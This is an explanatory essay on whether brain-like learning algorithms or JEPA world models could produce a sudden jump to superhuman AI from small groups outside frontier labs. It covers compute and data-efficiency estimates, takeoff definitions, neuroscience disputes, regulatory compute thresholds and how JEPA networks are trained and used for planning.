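# Brain-like and world-model AI as possible sources of a sudden advance from outside the leading labs

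## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

Nearly all of the most capable AI systems of 2026 are language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text. A minority of researchers expect general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, to come from a different kind of system. Some look to learning algorithms modelled on the brain, some to networks that learn from video how the physical world changes, and some to agents that perceive and act to keep their own surprise low. A smaller group within that minority also expects the change to come suddenly and from outside the leading companies.

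In this scenario, a small group with modest hardware works for years on a learning method that few people notice, because its results look weak compared with those of language models. Then the method starts to work, and within two years, perhaps within months, the group has a system that overtakes every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) guesses that training would take something like one consumer gaming graphics card. He also guesses that it would take 0–30 person-years of research to get from a method that looks irrelevant to one that outperforms human thinking in essentially every field.

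The argument rests on four claims.

1. A learning method exists that needs far less computing power than language models do.
2. Someone will find it while language models still fall short of general intelligence.
3. Once the method works at all, it passes quickly through the human range.
4. Its finders stay ahead long enough for the lead to matter.

A sudden jump, whoever makes it, needs both a method that uses less computation (claim 1) and a quick passage (claim 3). Suppose the method exists but improves the way most engineering does. The first version matches language models, the next halves the computation needed, and so on for a decade. The total saving could reach a thousandfold without a sudden jump in any year. The saving is just as necessary, because a system that jumps ahead on existing chips is, by definition, getting more capability from the same computation. Without that saving,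 a system can advance only as fast as its owners add hardware.

For the jump to come from an outsider, the finders must also keep their lead (claim 4). If a frontier lab reads about the method and reproduces it within a month on vastly more hardware, the sudden advance still happens, but it comes from a leading lab. How long the lead has to last depends on how quickly the method leads to superhuman ability. A three-month head start means little if that takes two years, but may be decisive if it takes a week. A low training cost makes it easier for an outsider to get in, but harder to remain the only one with such a system. Byrnes expects that once the method is public, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train one from scratch.

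Claim 2 concerns the circumstances in which a new method would arrive. If language models reach general intelligence first, they will probably do much of the research that follows, and a new method would be part of a transformation already under way. Much then depends on how general intelligence is defined. Byrnes sets a high bar, requiring an AI to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human intervention.

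A paradigm is a family of AI systems that share a basic way of learning, and new paradigms can differ from the current one to varying degrees. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes an evolutionary tree in which today's chatbots share a recent ancestor, the transformer (the 2017 network design they run on), and an older one, the deep learning of about 2010. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, wants to abandon language models but keep deep learning. Byrnes expects a learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out.

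An outsider is a start-up, academic group or individual with far less computing power than a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable models of its day. Outsiders can be well funded. Flapping Airplanes, a research lab founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data and computing power, raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). "Modest hardware" ranges from a desktop machine to a rented cluster.

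### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token, so a probability of a half gives a penalty of one bit and a probability of an eighth gives three bits. Researchers call the average penalty the loss. The program repeats this step over roughly 10^13 tokens. In a 2024 conversation excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun estimated that a person reading eight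 hours a day would take 170,000 years to read that much text.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers to a request, and people rate them. LeCun and Manyika (2026) explain in *Learning Abstractions* that when the answer is a program or a mathematical proof, a computer can run or check it, so no human rater is needed. Training then adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

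Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, in which the network learns to produce what humans produced in the same context. Byrnes holds that language models get almost all their power from imitation, and that this naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, since a model can be rewarded for a proof that passes a proof checker even if no human ever wrote it. The more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, the less well his description fits it.

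Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, floating-point operations) used to train a model, over both stages. The pseudonymous forum writer backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, based on statements by Anthropic and its staff, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. *Highlights* gives the speed of an H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, as about 4 × 10^15 operations a second. One such chip running at that rate for a year would perform about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, roughly one eight-hundredth of 10^26.

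As of December 2026 the language-model paradigm is still advancing quickly. Kaplan compares curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic that show pretraining loss falling over time at both companies. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Language models have also begun to help build their successors. Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This progress narrows the window that claim 2 needs but does not close it, because a paradigm can improve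 quickly and still stop short of Byrnes's bar.

### Compute efficiency and sample efficiency

Compute efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a given capability. Epoch AI explains it with a graph. Plot capability against training compute for an existing method and you get a rising line. A better method shifts the line to the left, because it reaches each level with less computation, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. Multiply that gain by the compute actually spent and you get what researchers call effective compute:

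effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A group with a thousandth of a frontier lab's hardware would therefore need a thousandfold gain over the lab's method to draw level.

The picture assumes that the two lines run parallel, but they may not. Epoch AI reports an experiment from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older kind of network it displaced. The transformer's gain over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. An advantage that grows with scale most helps whoever owns the most hardware. A new method of this kind could be a large advance and still do little for an outsider, who might see only a small benefit in small experiments and be unable to run large ones.

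Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a method needs. It can rise while compute efficiency falls. For example, if two programs learn the same card game to the same standard, one might need fewer games but more computation than the other.

| | Games played | Rehearsals per game | Operations per game or rehearsal | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1,000,000 | none | 10^9 | 10^15 |
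| Program B | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10^9 | about 10^16 |

Program B replays each game a thousand times in its own simulation before playing the next. It learns from a hundredth as much experience as Program A but uses ten times as much computation. B would be the better choice if each game put an hour of wear on an expensive robot, but A would be better if games were free. An outsider short of chips would be worse off with B, even if its learning looked more human.

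Claims about new methods are often about data, but readers easily mistake them for claims about hardware. Flapping Airplanes, for example, says humans are between a hundred thousand and a million times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Even if that is exactly right, it leaves open how much computation the brain uses to learn so much from so little data.

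The figure also depends on what one counts as data. In the Fridman interview, LeCun estimates that a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10^15 bytes of visual input, fifty times the roughly 2 × 10^13 bytes of text used to train a language model. The commentary in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites an estimate of the optic nerve's capacity ten times lower than his, and adds that the real information content is probably lower by orders of magnitude. So a child learns from far fewer words than a language model, but perhaps from more raw input. Which comparison matters depends on how much of a child's knowledge comes from sight.

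### Discontinuity and sharp takeoff

A discontinuity is a jump in capability worth several years of progress at the earlier rate. This threshold is meant to exclude releases that are impressive but smaller. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, fell short of this threshold. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, it scored about 8 points above a model released two months earlier, by a rough reading of Anthropic's chart in *Over eight months of progress in two*. The earlier trend was 15.7 points a year, so the gain was worth about six months of progress. That is very fast, but a jump worth three years would have been about 47 points.

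Acceleration, by contrast, means faster progress without a sudden jump. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the same index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024.

Sharp takeoff means going from AI of little consequence to AI far beyond humans within about two years. Byrnes applies the starting point only to the new paradigm, since language models already matter a great deal. He thinks the change might take as long as two years, but that one training run might also cross both thresholds in the same week. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose work Byrnes treats as the main statement of the opposite view, describes a smooth takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Byrnes does not expect a slower doubling like this to give warning.

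A discontinuity and a sharp takeoff can occur separately. A new way of controlling robots that delivered five years of progress in one release would be a discontinuity, even if the robots remained clumsier than people. A takeoff can also be sharp without any single jump, if AI systems speed up AI research month after month. *AI 2027*, a forecast built around language models, describes a takeoff of this kind. Byrnes describes the forecast as involving millions of person-years of research, whereas he expects thirty at most.

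### Who expects what

Belief in a new method and belief in a sharp takeoff do not go together reliably.

- Steven Byrnes expects a brain-like method and a sharp takeoff from it, whether or not AI systems improve themselves along the way.
- *AI 2027* has the world changing radically within months, starting from language models.
- Paul Christiano expects weaker versions of any powerful technology to come first, and so a smooth takeoff.
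- Scott Alexander gives a new paradigm a 25 per cent chance of arriving within three to five years, but thinks frontier labs would supply the computing power and progress would continue at the old rate.
- Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed rate language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, and their company Oak Lab aims at a continually learning mind that runs on 20 watts, as they explain in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.
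- David Silver's start-up Ineffable Intelligence seeks superintelligence through the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.
- Yann LeCun left Meta to build world models at his start-up AMI Labs and thinks language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports, though he has specified that he means a dead end on the way to human-level AI and still finds them useful, in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*.

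LeCun is the clearest example of someone who champions new methods but rejects the sudden scenario. He believes that AI needs a few more conceptual breakthroughs, yet in his conversation with Manyika he dismissed the idea of ten people reaching general AI in secret within a few years as "complete BS", because he thinks a problem this hard takes the whole scientific community. He told Fridman that human-level AI is "not going to be an event". In the same interview he guessed that matching the brain's computing power would take 100,000 to a million graphics processors, which puts him at odds with Byrnes, who thinks one might be enough. In October 2026 he told Forlini (2026) that he was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

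## The case that an AI built like the brain would arrive suddenly

Byrnes starts from the human brain because nothing else yet meets his standard for general intelligence. People start companies and run them for decades without help from a smarter being, so at least one algorithm can do this. He expects what he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning general AI that uses the same kinds of learning algorithm as the brain. Its makers would have to work out how the brain learns, but they would not have to copy it neuron by neuron. He thinks the answer is short enough for a small group to find.

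### One algorithm, one design

Byrnes considers the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, the main source of human intelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1* he describes it as 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, which all start out random and run more or less the same learning algorithm. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers compute. Byrnes argues that anyone with a correct and complete theory could turn it into a program that sees, talks, plans and does science. Since the existing simulations are toys, he concludes that nobody has such a theory.

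Cortical uniformity is the idea that every part of the cortex runs a similar algorithm. Byrnes gives his evidence for it in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of an online series that he last revised in January 2026. Different patches of cortex handle vision, hearing, movement and language, yet the tissue looks much alike. A single learning algorithm could explain this if each patch receives different input, just as one transformer design can learn to produce text, images or robot movements. Regions with three layers also blend gradually into regions with six. Byrnes argues that two unrelated algorithms would not blend like that, because there is no series of useful intermediate programs between, say, a sorting routine and a solver of logic puzzles.

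Byrnes's second argument does not depend on uniformity. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it cannot list each of the about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, in an adult brain. It must contain a much shorter recipe, which includes rules for learning. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans, all with the same brain design, went on to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. Byrnes infers that the design has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that works on almost any problem.

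This leads Byrnes to a more radical picture of AI than most forecasters have. He thinks one well-designed AI could learn the work of a new industry without anyone adapting it. A person who takes the controls of an unfamiliar robot improves within hours, with no research project to prepare the brain for it, and he expects the same of such an AI. Economists expect people to adapt AI to each new industry, and many AI researchers expect other AIs to do it.

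One objection is that if so powerful a method were possible, somebody would probably have found it already. Byrnes concedes that sudden, valuable breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare, but he lists a few, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. In 2025 he also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that remained unresolved despite a million-dollar prize, to illustrate that a problem can be hard to solve and still have a short answer.

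### A learner and a set of drives

Byrnes thinks only part of the brain learns in this way. In *Two subsystems*, from the same series, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. Its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than random ones, and they improve only with experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It works from birth, follows rules set by evolution, and sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem.

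Byrnes calls these signals innate drives. In his simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a person's rewards gaining status, so two rather similar learners acquire very different skills. Reflexes that an animal needs before it can learn them bypass the learner. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, often a bird of prey, and makes them run. The genome could not attach that reflex to the visual cortex, because it cannot specify in advance which neurons there will come to represent a bird. Byrnes thinks this is why mammals have two visual systems, one learned and one built in.

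The division reduces what researchers would have to discover. The contents of an adult's cortex are complicated, but learning produces them, so programmers need only the learning rule, a rough layout and some drives. Byrnes thinks an artificial learner would need curiosity, and perhaps a pull towards human speech and activity, at least early in training. He thinks programmers could leave out hunger and fear of spiders. They could also leave out the social instincts behind kindness, which is the main reason he finds the prospect frightening. He treats the cerebellum as optional too, since people born without one can live independently and hold jobs.

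### What neuroscientists dispute

Byrnes says he cannot tell whether most neuroscientists agree with him, because few of them ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He says evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would disagree, because they hold that the cortex contains specialised, evolved modules, and he groups the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum with them. He also expects disagreement from researchers who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", comparing a newborn's cortex to a network that has already learned a good deal.

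The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals owe most of their behaviour to wiring rules in the genome and little to clever learning algorithms. He agrees that the genome is far too small to list every connection, so evolution had to compress the wiring into rules. The size of the genome therefore cannot show which view is right, since a gigabyte could hold either a general learning algorithm or compact instructions for building specialised circuits. Byrnes replies that Zador discusses the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex might differ sharply from the brainstem.

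Experiments on newborns could help show how much the brain learns, but they are hard to interpret. A baby has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn by three months, and behaviour that appears innate may come from the brainstem. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue or respond the same way to flashing lights. Byrnes finds some support for learning in the brain's fine wiring. The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny neurons that seem to mix their inputs at random, and the equivalent connections differ between genetically identical fruit flies. Any circuit that uses the output of random wiring has to learn what that output means. This is good evidence for learning in those places, but weaker evidence about the cortex as a whole, where one study distinguished 180 areas.

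Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic outside view of the theory, cites a 2023 mouse study which found that a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if the steering part of the brain holds most of the custom-built machinery and the learning part is generic. The essay also calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

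The essay disagrees with Byrnes about what remains to be discovered. It argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network designs and learning rules, and that they have yet to learn from the brain's training signals, of which there may be hundreds or thousands. Working these out might take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* likewise quotes the neuroscientist Beren Millidge as saying that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If they are right, an outsider may have no large discovery left to make about the learning system itself. Byrnes can answer that a competent AI needs only a few of the brain's drives, but nobody has tested this by building one.

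### How many operations a childhood takes

One can estimate the training compute of a brain-like AI by treating growing up as a training run:

training compute = brain's operations per second × seconds of growing up

Twenty years contain about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. The brain's speed is harder to estimate. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating it. The method he trusted most starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it must perform 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. He thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough, and saw a less than 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus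 on this.

Byrnes gives a lower estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He takes the smaller number of synapses and assumes one operation per signal, which gives at most 10^14. He then divides by about 100, because a program that uses the brain's method doesn't have to simulate its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but would need vastly more to simulate each transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. The analogy supports some reduction but doesn't establish its size, and Byrnes says he is stating the factor of 100 "without justification".

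The table multiplies each speed by twenty years. The gaming card is the Nvidia RTX 4090 he uses, which runs at 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second. The last column uses 10^26 operations, the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

| Assumed speed of the brain (operations per second) | Operations in 20 years | Time on one gaming card | Fraction of a 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (Byrnes, after the hundredfold cut) | 6 × 10^20 | 3 months | 1/160,000 |
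| 10^14 (Byrnes's upper bound) | 6 × 10^22 | 24 years | 1/1,600 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith, more likely than not enough) | 6 × 10^23 | 240 years | 1/160 |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's range) | 6 × 10^25 | 24,000 years | about 2/3 |

The claim about a single gaming card depends on the hundredfold cut. Without it, the card would need 24 years even at Byrnes's upper bound. He allows that training on one card might take many months, and expects researchers to use about ten H100s instead. At the peak rate of 4 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, ten would perform about 5 × 10^22 operations in two weeks, nearly enough for the table's second row, but real programs run well below the peak. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* adds that graphics cards reach such speeds only when multiplying dense grids of numbers, whereas the brain's signals are sparse. An algorithm that needed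 sparse operations would run much more slowly than the table suggests.

Memory may also be a problem. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of learned information, which would fit on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That much would not fit on the card he had in mind, but he kept his conclusion about the gaming PC. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brains and AI, estimated that training would require about a thousand graphics cards, because of memory rather than speed.

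A well-funded start-up could still afford training under any of these corrections. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a human lifetime of computation, assuming 3 × 10^23 operations, cost about $200,000 in 2025, and expected the cost to fall to $30,000 within five years. An outsider could afford that even if Byrnes's estimate for a gaming card is hundreds of times too low.

The most important assumption is that one childhood of learning is enough. Byrnes points out that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested a ratio of several hundred million. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needed about 10^10 operations to label a picture and 10^19 to train. With a ratio of 300 million and a brain speed of 10^14 operations per second, training would take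 about 10^30 operations, ten thousand times as many as a 10^26-operation training run. The choice of ratio changes the training estimate by seven powers of ten, while Byrnes's upper bound and Carlsmith's preferred figure for brain speed differ by only one.

Byrnes attributes the gap between brains and current AI to different algorithms, but has no firm explanation for it. His case is strongest if the cortex starts near random, because then a child shows that twenty years of experience is enough. If evolution has already done the equivalent of pretraining, an AI that starts from random numbers must make up for that somehow, and twenty years is too low an estimate. The price of the hardware therefore depends on which view of newborns is right.

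Byrnes's estimate of 75 per cent that one gaming PC could run a human-level AI applies to the state of the art about three years after researchers learn how to build such a system. For a sudden arrival from a basement, the first version would have to need little computing power. Byrnes expects researchers to do much of the work on efficiency earlier, while the method still looks irrelevant, since nobody wants to wait a year for an experiment to finish. But he says that if he is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss one of the brain's principles and make up for it with brute force. That would favour whoever owns the largest data centres.

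### Why it would look useless until it was nearly finished

Low training costs alone would not make progress sudden, so Byrnes relies on a difference in how language models and brain-like AI become useful. Even an early language model can draft a passable letter because it imitates human writing. A brain-like learner does not learn by this kind of imitation, so it lacks that head start. A person who hears a sentence she does not understand says "huh?", while a language model in pretraining becomes more likely to produce that sentence in the same context. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language without having one around them, which a language model trained without grammatical text would not do.

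The new method also has to compete with language models. Few people will notice or pay for it until it does something that language models cannot, which is hard. Byrnes expects that it will probably be seen much like probabilistic programming, an approach to AI that wins on a few benchmarks and has devoted followers but is ignored by most researchers. In early 2026, he compared developing it to working on a rocket engine in a world of aeroplanes. Observers dismiss a new rocket part because it doesn't improve aeroplanes or earn any money.

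He thinks most of the hard work is over by the time the method is clearly relevant. Any obstacle that would keep it from becoming superhuman would probably also have kept it from using language or doing valuable intellectual work. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, and making it far better than any human takes little more. The comparison is helpful but favors his argument, since a board game has fixed rules and a definite winner, and the program can play as many games as its hardware allows. An AI that founds companies would have to learn from results that take longer to arrive and are harder to interpret.

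Byrnes sees many ways to improve a system once it reaches human level. Its owners could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, make a million copies or merge what the copies have learned. The obvious reply, which he associates with Paul Christiano, is that developers would use all these tricks earlier, to make up for weaknesses in a less capable system, so progress would be smooth. Byrnes answers that slow progress would require some missing ingredient to limit its rate. The system would have to be able to do impressive things without this ingredient, yet developing it would have to be hard enough to keep the system below superhuman level through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He says he cannot think of such an ingredient.

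Critics of this argument describe ways the advance could be gradual. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposes that efficiency could improve over time, with early versions needing perhaps a thousand times the brain's computation. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests that the brain might combine some twenty separate innovations, which the genome has ample room to encode. Evolution works in small steps, so each innovation should have been useful when it appeared, and a machine with only some of them might match an unskilled worker. A third commenter replies that engineers who copy a finished machine do not follow the order of its evolution. A modern steam engine copied piece by piece may not run until the last piece is in place.

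The steam engine shows that a copy can succeed abruptly even when the original developed gradually. Abrupt success is more likely if researchers copy a finished design than if they invent their own, with working prototypes along the way. Byrnes leans towards expecting them to copy. He thinks that once researchers understand the brain's method in outline, they will quickly find whatever is missing in the 100,000 existing papers on its details. However, those papers have not yet produced the outline, and even if they contain the answers, finding them may be slow. In a July 2026 note, Byrnes adds that language models have improved in a long series of steps largely because they rely on data and computation, so their history is weak evidence about brain-like AI.

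He uses the same reasoning to estimate that it would take 0–30 person-years of work to get from "clearly relevant" to superintelligence (AI far beyond humans). A team of fifteen could do thirty person-years of work in two years. Training runs would not delay them long, because he expects an AI to go from random numbers to adult level in a couple of weeks. That is about five hundred times faster than a human childhood, and the speed-up would come from faster processing and many copies learning in parallel. Learning from reading and simulated worlds could be sped up this much, but practice with physical objects would be harder to accelerate.

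Byrnes does not need AI to improve itself for any of this. He explains the point with a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving the system

Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff from language models assume that improvement gets steadily harder, but that automated AI researchers increase the research effort faster than the difficulty grows. Byrnes assumes that the difficulty stays low from the first impressive result to superintelligence, so a small, constant effort is enough. He agrees that AI might then improve itself, but he thinks an AI able to do excellent AI research would already have passed the part of that range that people argue about, so self-improvement would only shorten an already short period. He thinks developers who chose to go slowly could extend that period by months at most.

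How fast the final stage goes is a separate question from when it happens. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that the new paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away, and stressed that nobody knows. By early 2026 he had stopped saying that language models would plateau, because they might keep improving in many respects while never matching the brain in others. He also admitted that he would not have predicted how capable they had become. He still expected a sharp takeoff.

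### Why limits on training compute would miss it

If training takes this little computation, Byrnes argues, knowing where every giant data centre is and what it runs helps governments only a little. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 covers frontier models trained with more than 10^26. The computation in a twenty-year childhood would stay below the European threshold unless the brain performs more than about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, and below the Californian one unless it performs more than ten times that. The regulatory problem therefore does not depend on the claim about the gaming card. Training would still fall below both thresholds if Carlsmith's preferred figure were right and one childhood were enough.

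Byrnes also considers the research itself nearly impossible to regulate, because it consists largely of people experimenting with small models and publishing the results. He notes that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, which spread anyway, and that courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional. He complains that campaigns against AI concentrate on language models, which lets researchers who want to replace those models present their work as the safe alternative.

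*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that even if training took a lot of computation, this would not help regulators much, because somebody would eventually leak the trained model, and adapting it would take far less computation than training it from scratch. The technology would still spread widely, but only after someone with a large data centre had built the first model. For an outsider to build it first, training would have to take little computation.

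## World models that predict in embedding space

Yann LeCun also expects human-level AI to come from something other than a language model, but unlike Byrnes he thinks a good part of the method already exists. He wants to build AI around a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action. The idea dates back to at least 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and use it to try out actions before taking them (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*).

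LeCun set out his plan in the 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Benzon, in *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, quotes the abstract's questions about how machines could learn as efficiently as animals do and how they could plan over several time horizons. The proposed design combines a world model with built-in motivation, much as Byrnes combines a learner with innate drives. Researchers have since developed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) further than any other part of the design. A JEPA is a network that predicts a learned summary of the missing or future input instead of the input itself.

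### Why LeCun wants to predict neither words nor pixels

LeCun argues that an agent has to foresee the consequences of its actions, and that it learns to do this by watching how the world behaves, whereas text only describes the world. Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that current large models are "not anywhere close to human intelligence" and have a very limited grasp of planning.

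In a 2024 study, researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to take a detour, where a driver with a mental map could have worked out another route. The study shows that a model can predict directions well without a usable map, but it concerns one model trained on one kind of text. Larger models evidently can plan in some fields, as Claude's share of Anthropic's own research suggests. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger for folding clothes than for writing software.

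LeCun thinks a network that learns from video by predicting the next frames pixel by pixel wastes most of its capacity. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, gives the example of a field of grass. Nobody can predict the exact position of each blade, yet a pixel-based loss penalises the network for every blade it gets wrong. A network that predicts a summary of the frames can leave out the grass and keep the path of a ball flying over it.

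Two experiments support this argument. *VJEPA* (2026) trained networks on artificial data that mixed a signal with irrelevant noise, then measured how much of each a simple readout could recover from the networks. At the highest noise level, the readout recovered about 50 per cent of the variation in the signal and 62 per cent of the variation in the noise from a network trained to reconstruct its input. It recovered more than 84 per cent of the variation in the signal from the joint-embedding networks.

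*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared four published video networks of similar size. The researchers attached the same predictor and planner to each network and used the combined system to control a simulated robot. Only the two networks trained by the JEPA method succeeded nearly every time. When the researchers played videos backwards, the outputs of these two were also the most likely to switch to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling. The four networks were trained on different collections of video, which could explain some of the gap. However, an older JEPA trained on about a tenth of the data did almost as well as its successor on the recognition tests, so the amount of data is probably not the main reason.

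### How a JEPA learns

The summary that a JEPA predicts, called an embedding, is a list of numbers. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, March 2026) describes a small JEPA of the same name that turns each video frame into a list of 192 numbers.

1. A network called the encoder turns the current frame into an embedding.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes this embedding and the action that followed, such as a movement of a robot's arm, and computes a guess at the next embedding.
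3. The encoder turns the frame that really came next into an embedding.
4. The training program adjusts both networks to make the guess closer to the real embedding.

The network doesn't have to generate images, which saves computation but allows a failure that researchers call collapse. If the encoder turns every frame into the same list of numbers, the predictor can always guess correctly, but the embeddings are useless. A network that predicts pixels can't fail in the same way, because the right answer comes from the camera and the network can't change it.

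One solution is to compute the targets with a second copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. Its parameters are a running average of the main encoder's recent parameters and aren't trained directly. This method, used in V-JEPA 2, works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that theorists understand it poorly.

Another cure adds variance and covariance terms to the loss, which penalise embeddings whose numbers barely differ from one frame to the next or all carry the same information. *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cures in small simulated worlds. In a maze, planning succeeded 54 per cent of the time with the penalties and 4 per cent with the slow-moving copy. V-JEPA 2 uses the copy successfully in a much larger network, so the result may not hold at every size.

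LeWorldModel uses a newer penalty called SIGReg, and its whole loss has just two terms:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

- L is the loss.
- zₜ₊₁ is the embedding of the frame that really came next.
- ẑₜ₊₁ is the predictor's guess, computed from the current embedding zₜ and the action aₜ.
- ‖ ‖² means the squared distance: subtract the two lists number by number, square each difference and add up the squares.
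- Z is the collection of embeddings in the current batch of training examples.
- λ is a weight that sets how much the second term counts, normally 0.1.

SIGReg measures how far the embeddings in a batch are from forming a round, bell-shaped cloud. Testing this directly is hard with 192 dimensions, so the program picks 1,024 random directions and looks at the cloud's shadow along each one:

SIGReg(Z) = average of T(Zu) over all the random directions u

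Zu is the set of positions along direction u, and T is a standard statistical test of how far those positions depart from a bell curve. If the encoder collapses, the positions along each direction all coincide, and the penalty is large. A theorem of Cramér and Wold implies that if the positions followed the bell curve in every direction, the embeddings as a whole would have the intended distribution. The designer tunes only λ, whereas the main earlier method of this kind had six such settings.

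### Planning with a picture of the goal

A trained JEPA predicts what an action will do, and a planning program uses those predictions to choose actions. The planner needs a goal, which in these experiments is usually a photograph of the finished task. The encoder turns the photograph into an embedding. The planner then uses the model to predict the results of different action sequences and looks for the one whose final embedding is nearest to that of the goal.

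Suppose a robot has to push a block across a table, and each embedding has two numbers instead of 192. The current picture has the embedding (0, 0) and the goal picture has (4, 3). The planner tries three sequences of actions.

| Sequence tried | Predicted final embedding | Squared distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push right, push right | (4, 0.5) | 0 + 6.25 = 6.25 |
| Push right, push away | (3.5, 2.5) | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
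| Push away, push away | (0.5, 4) | 12.25 + 1 = 13.25 |

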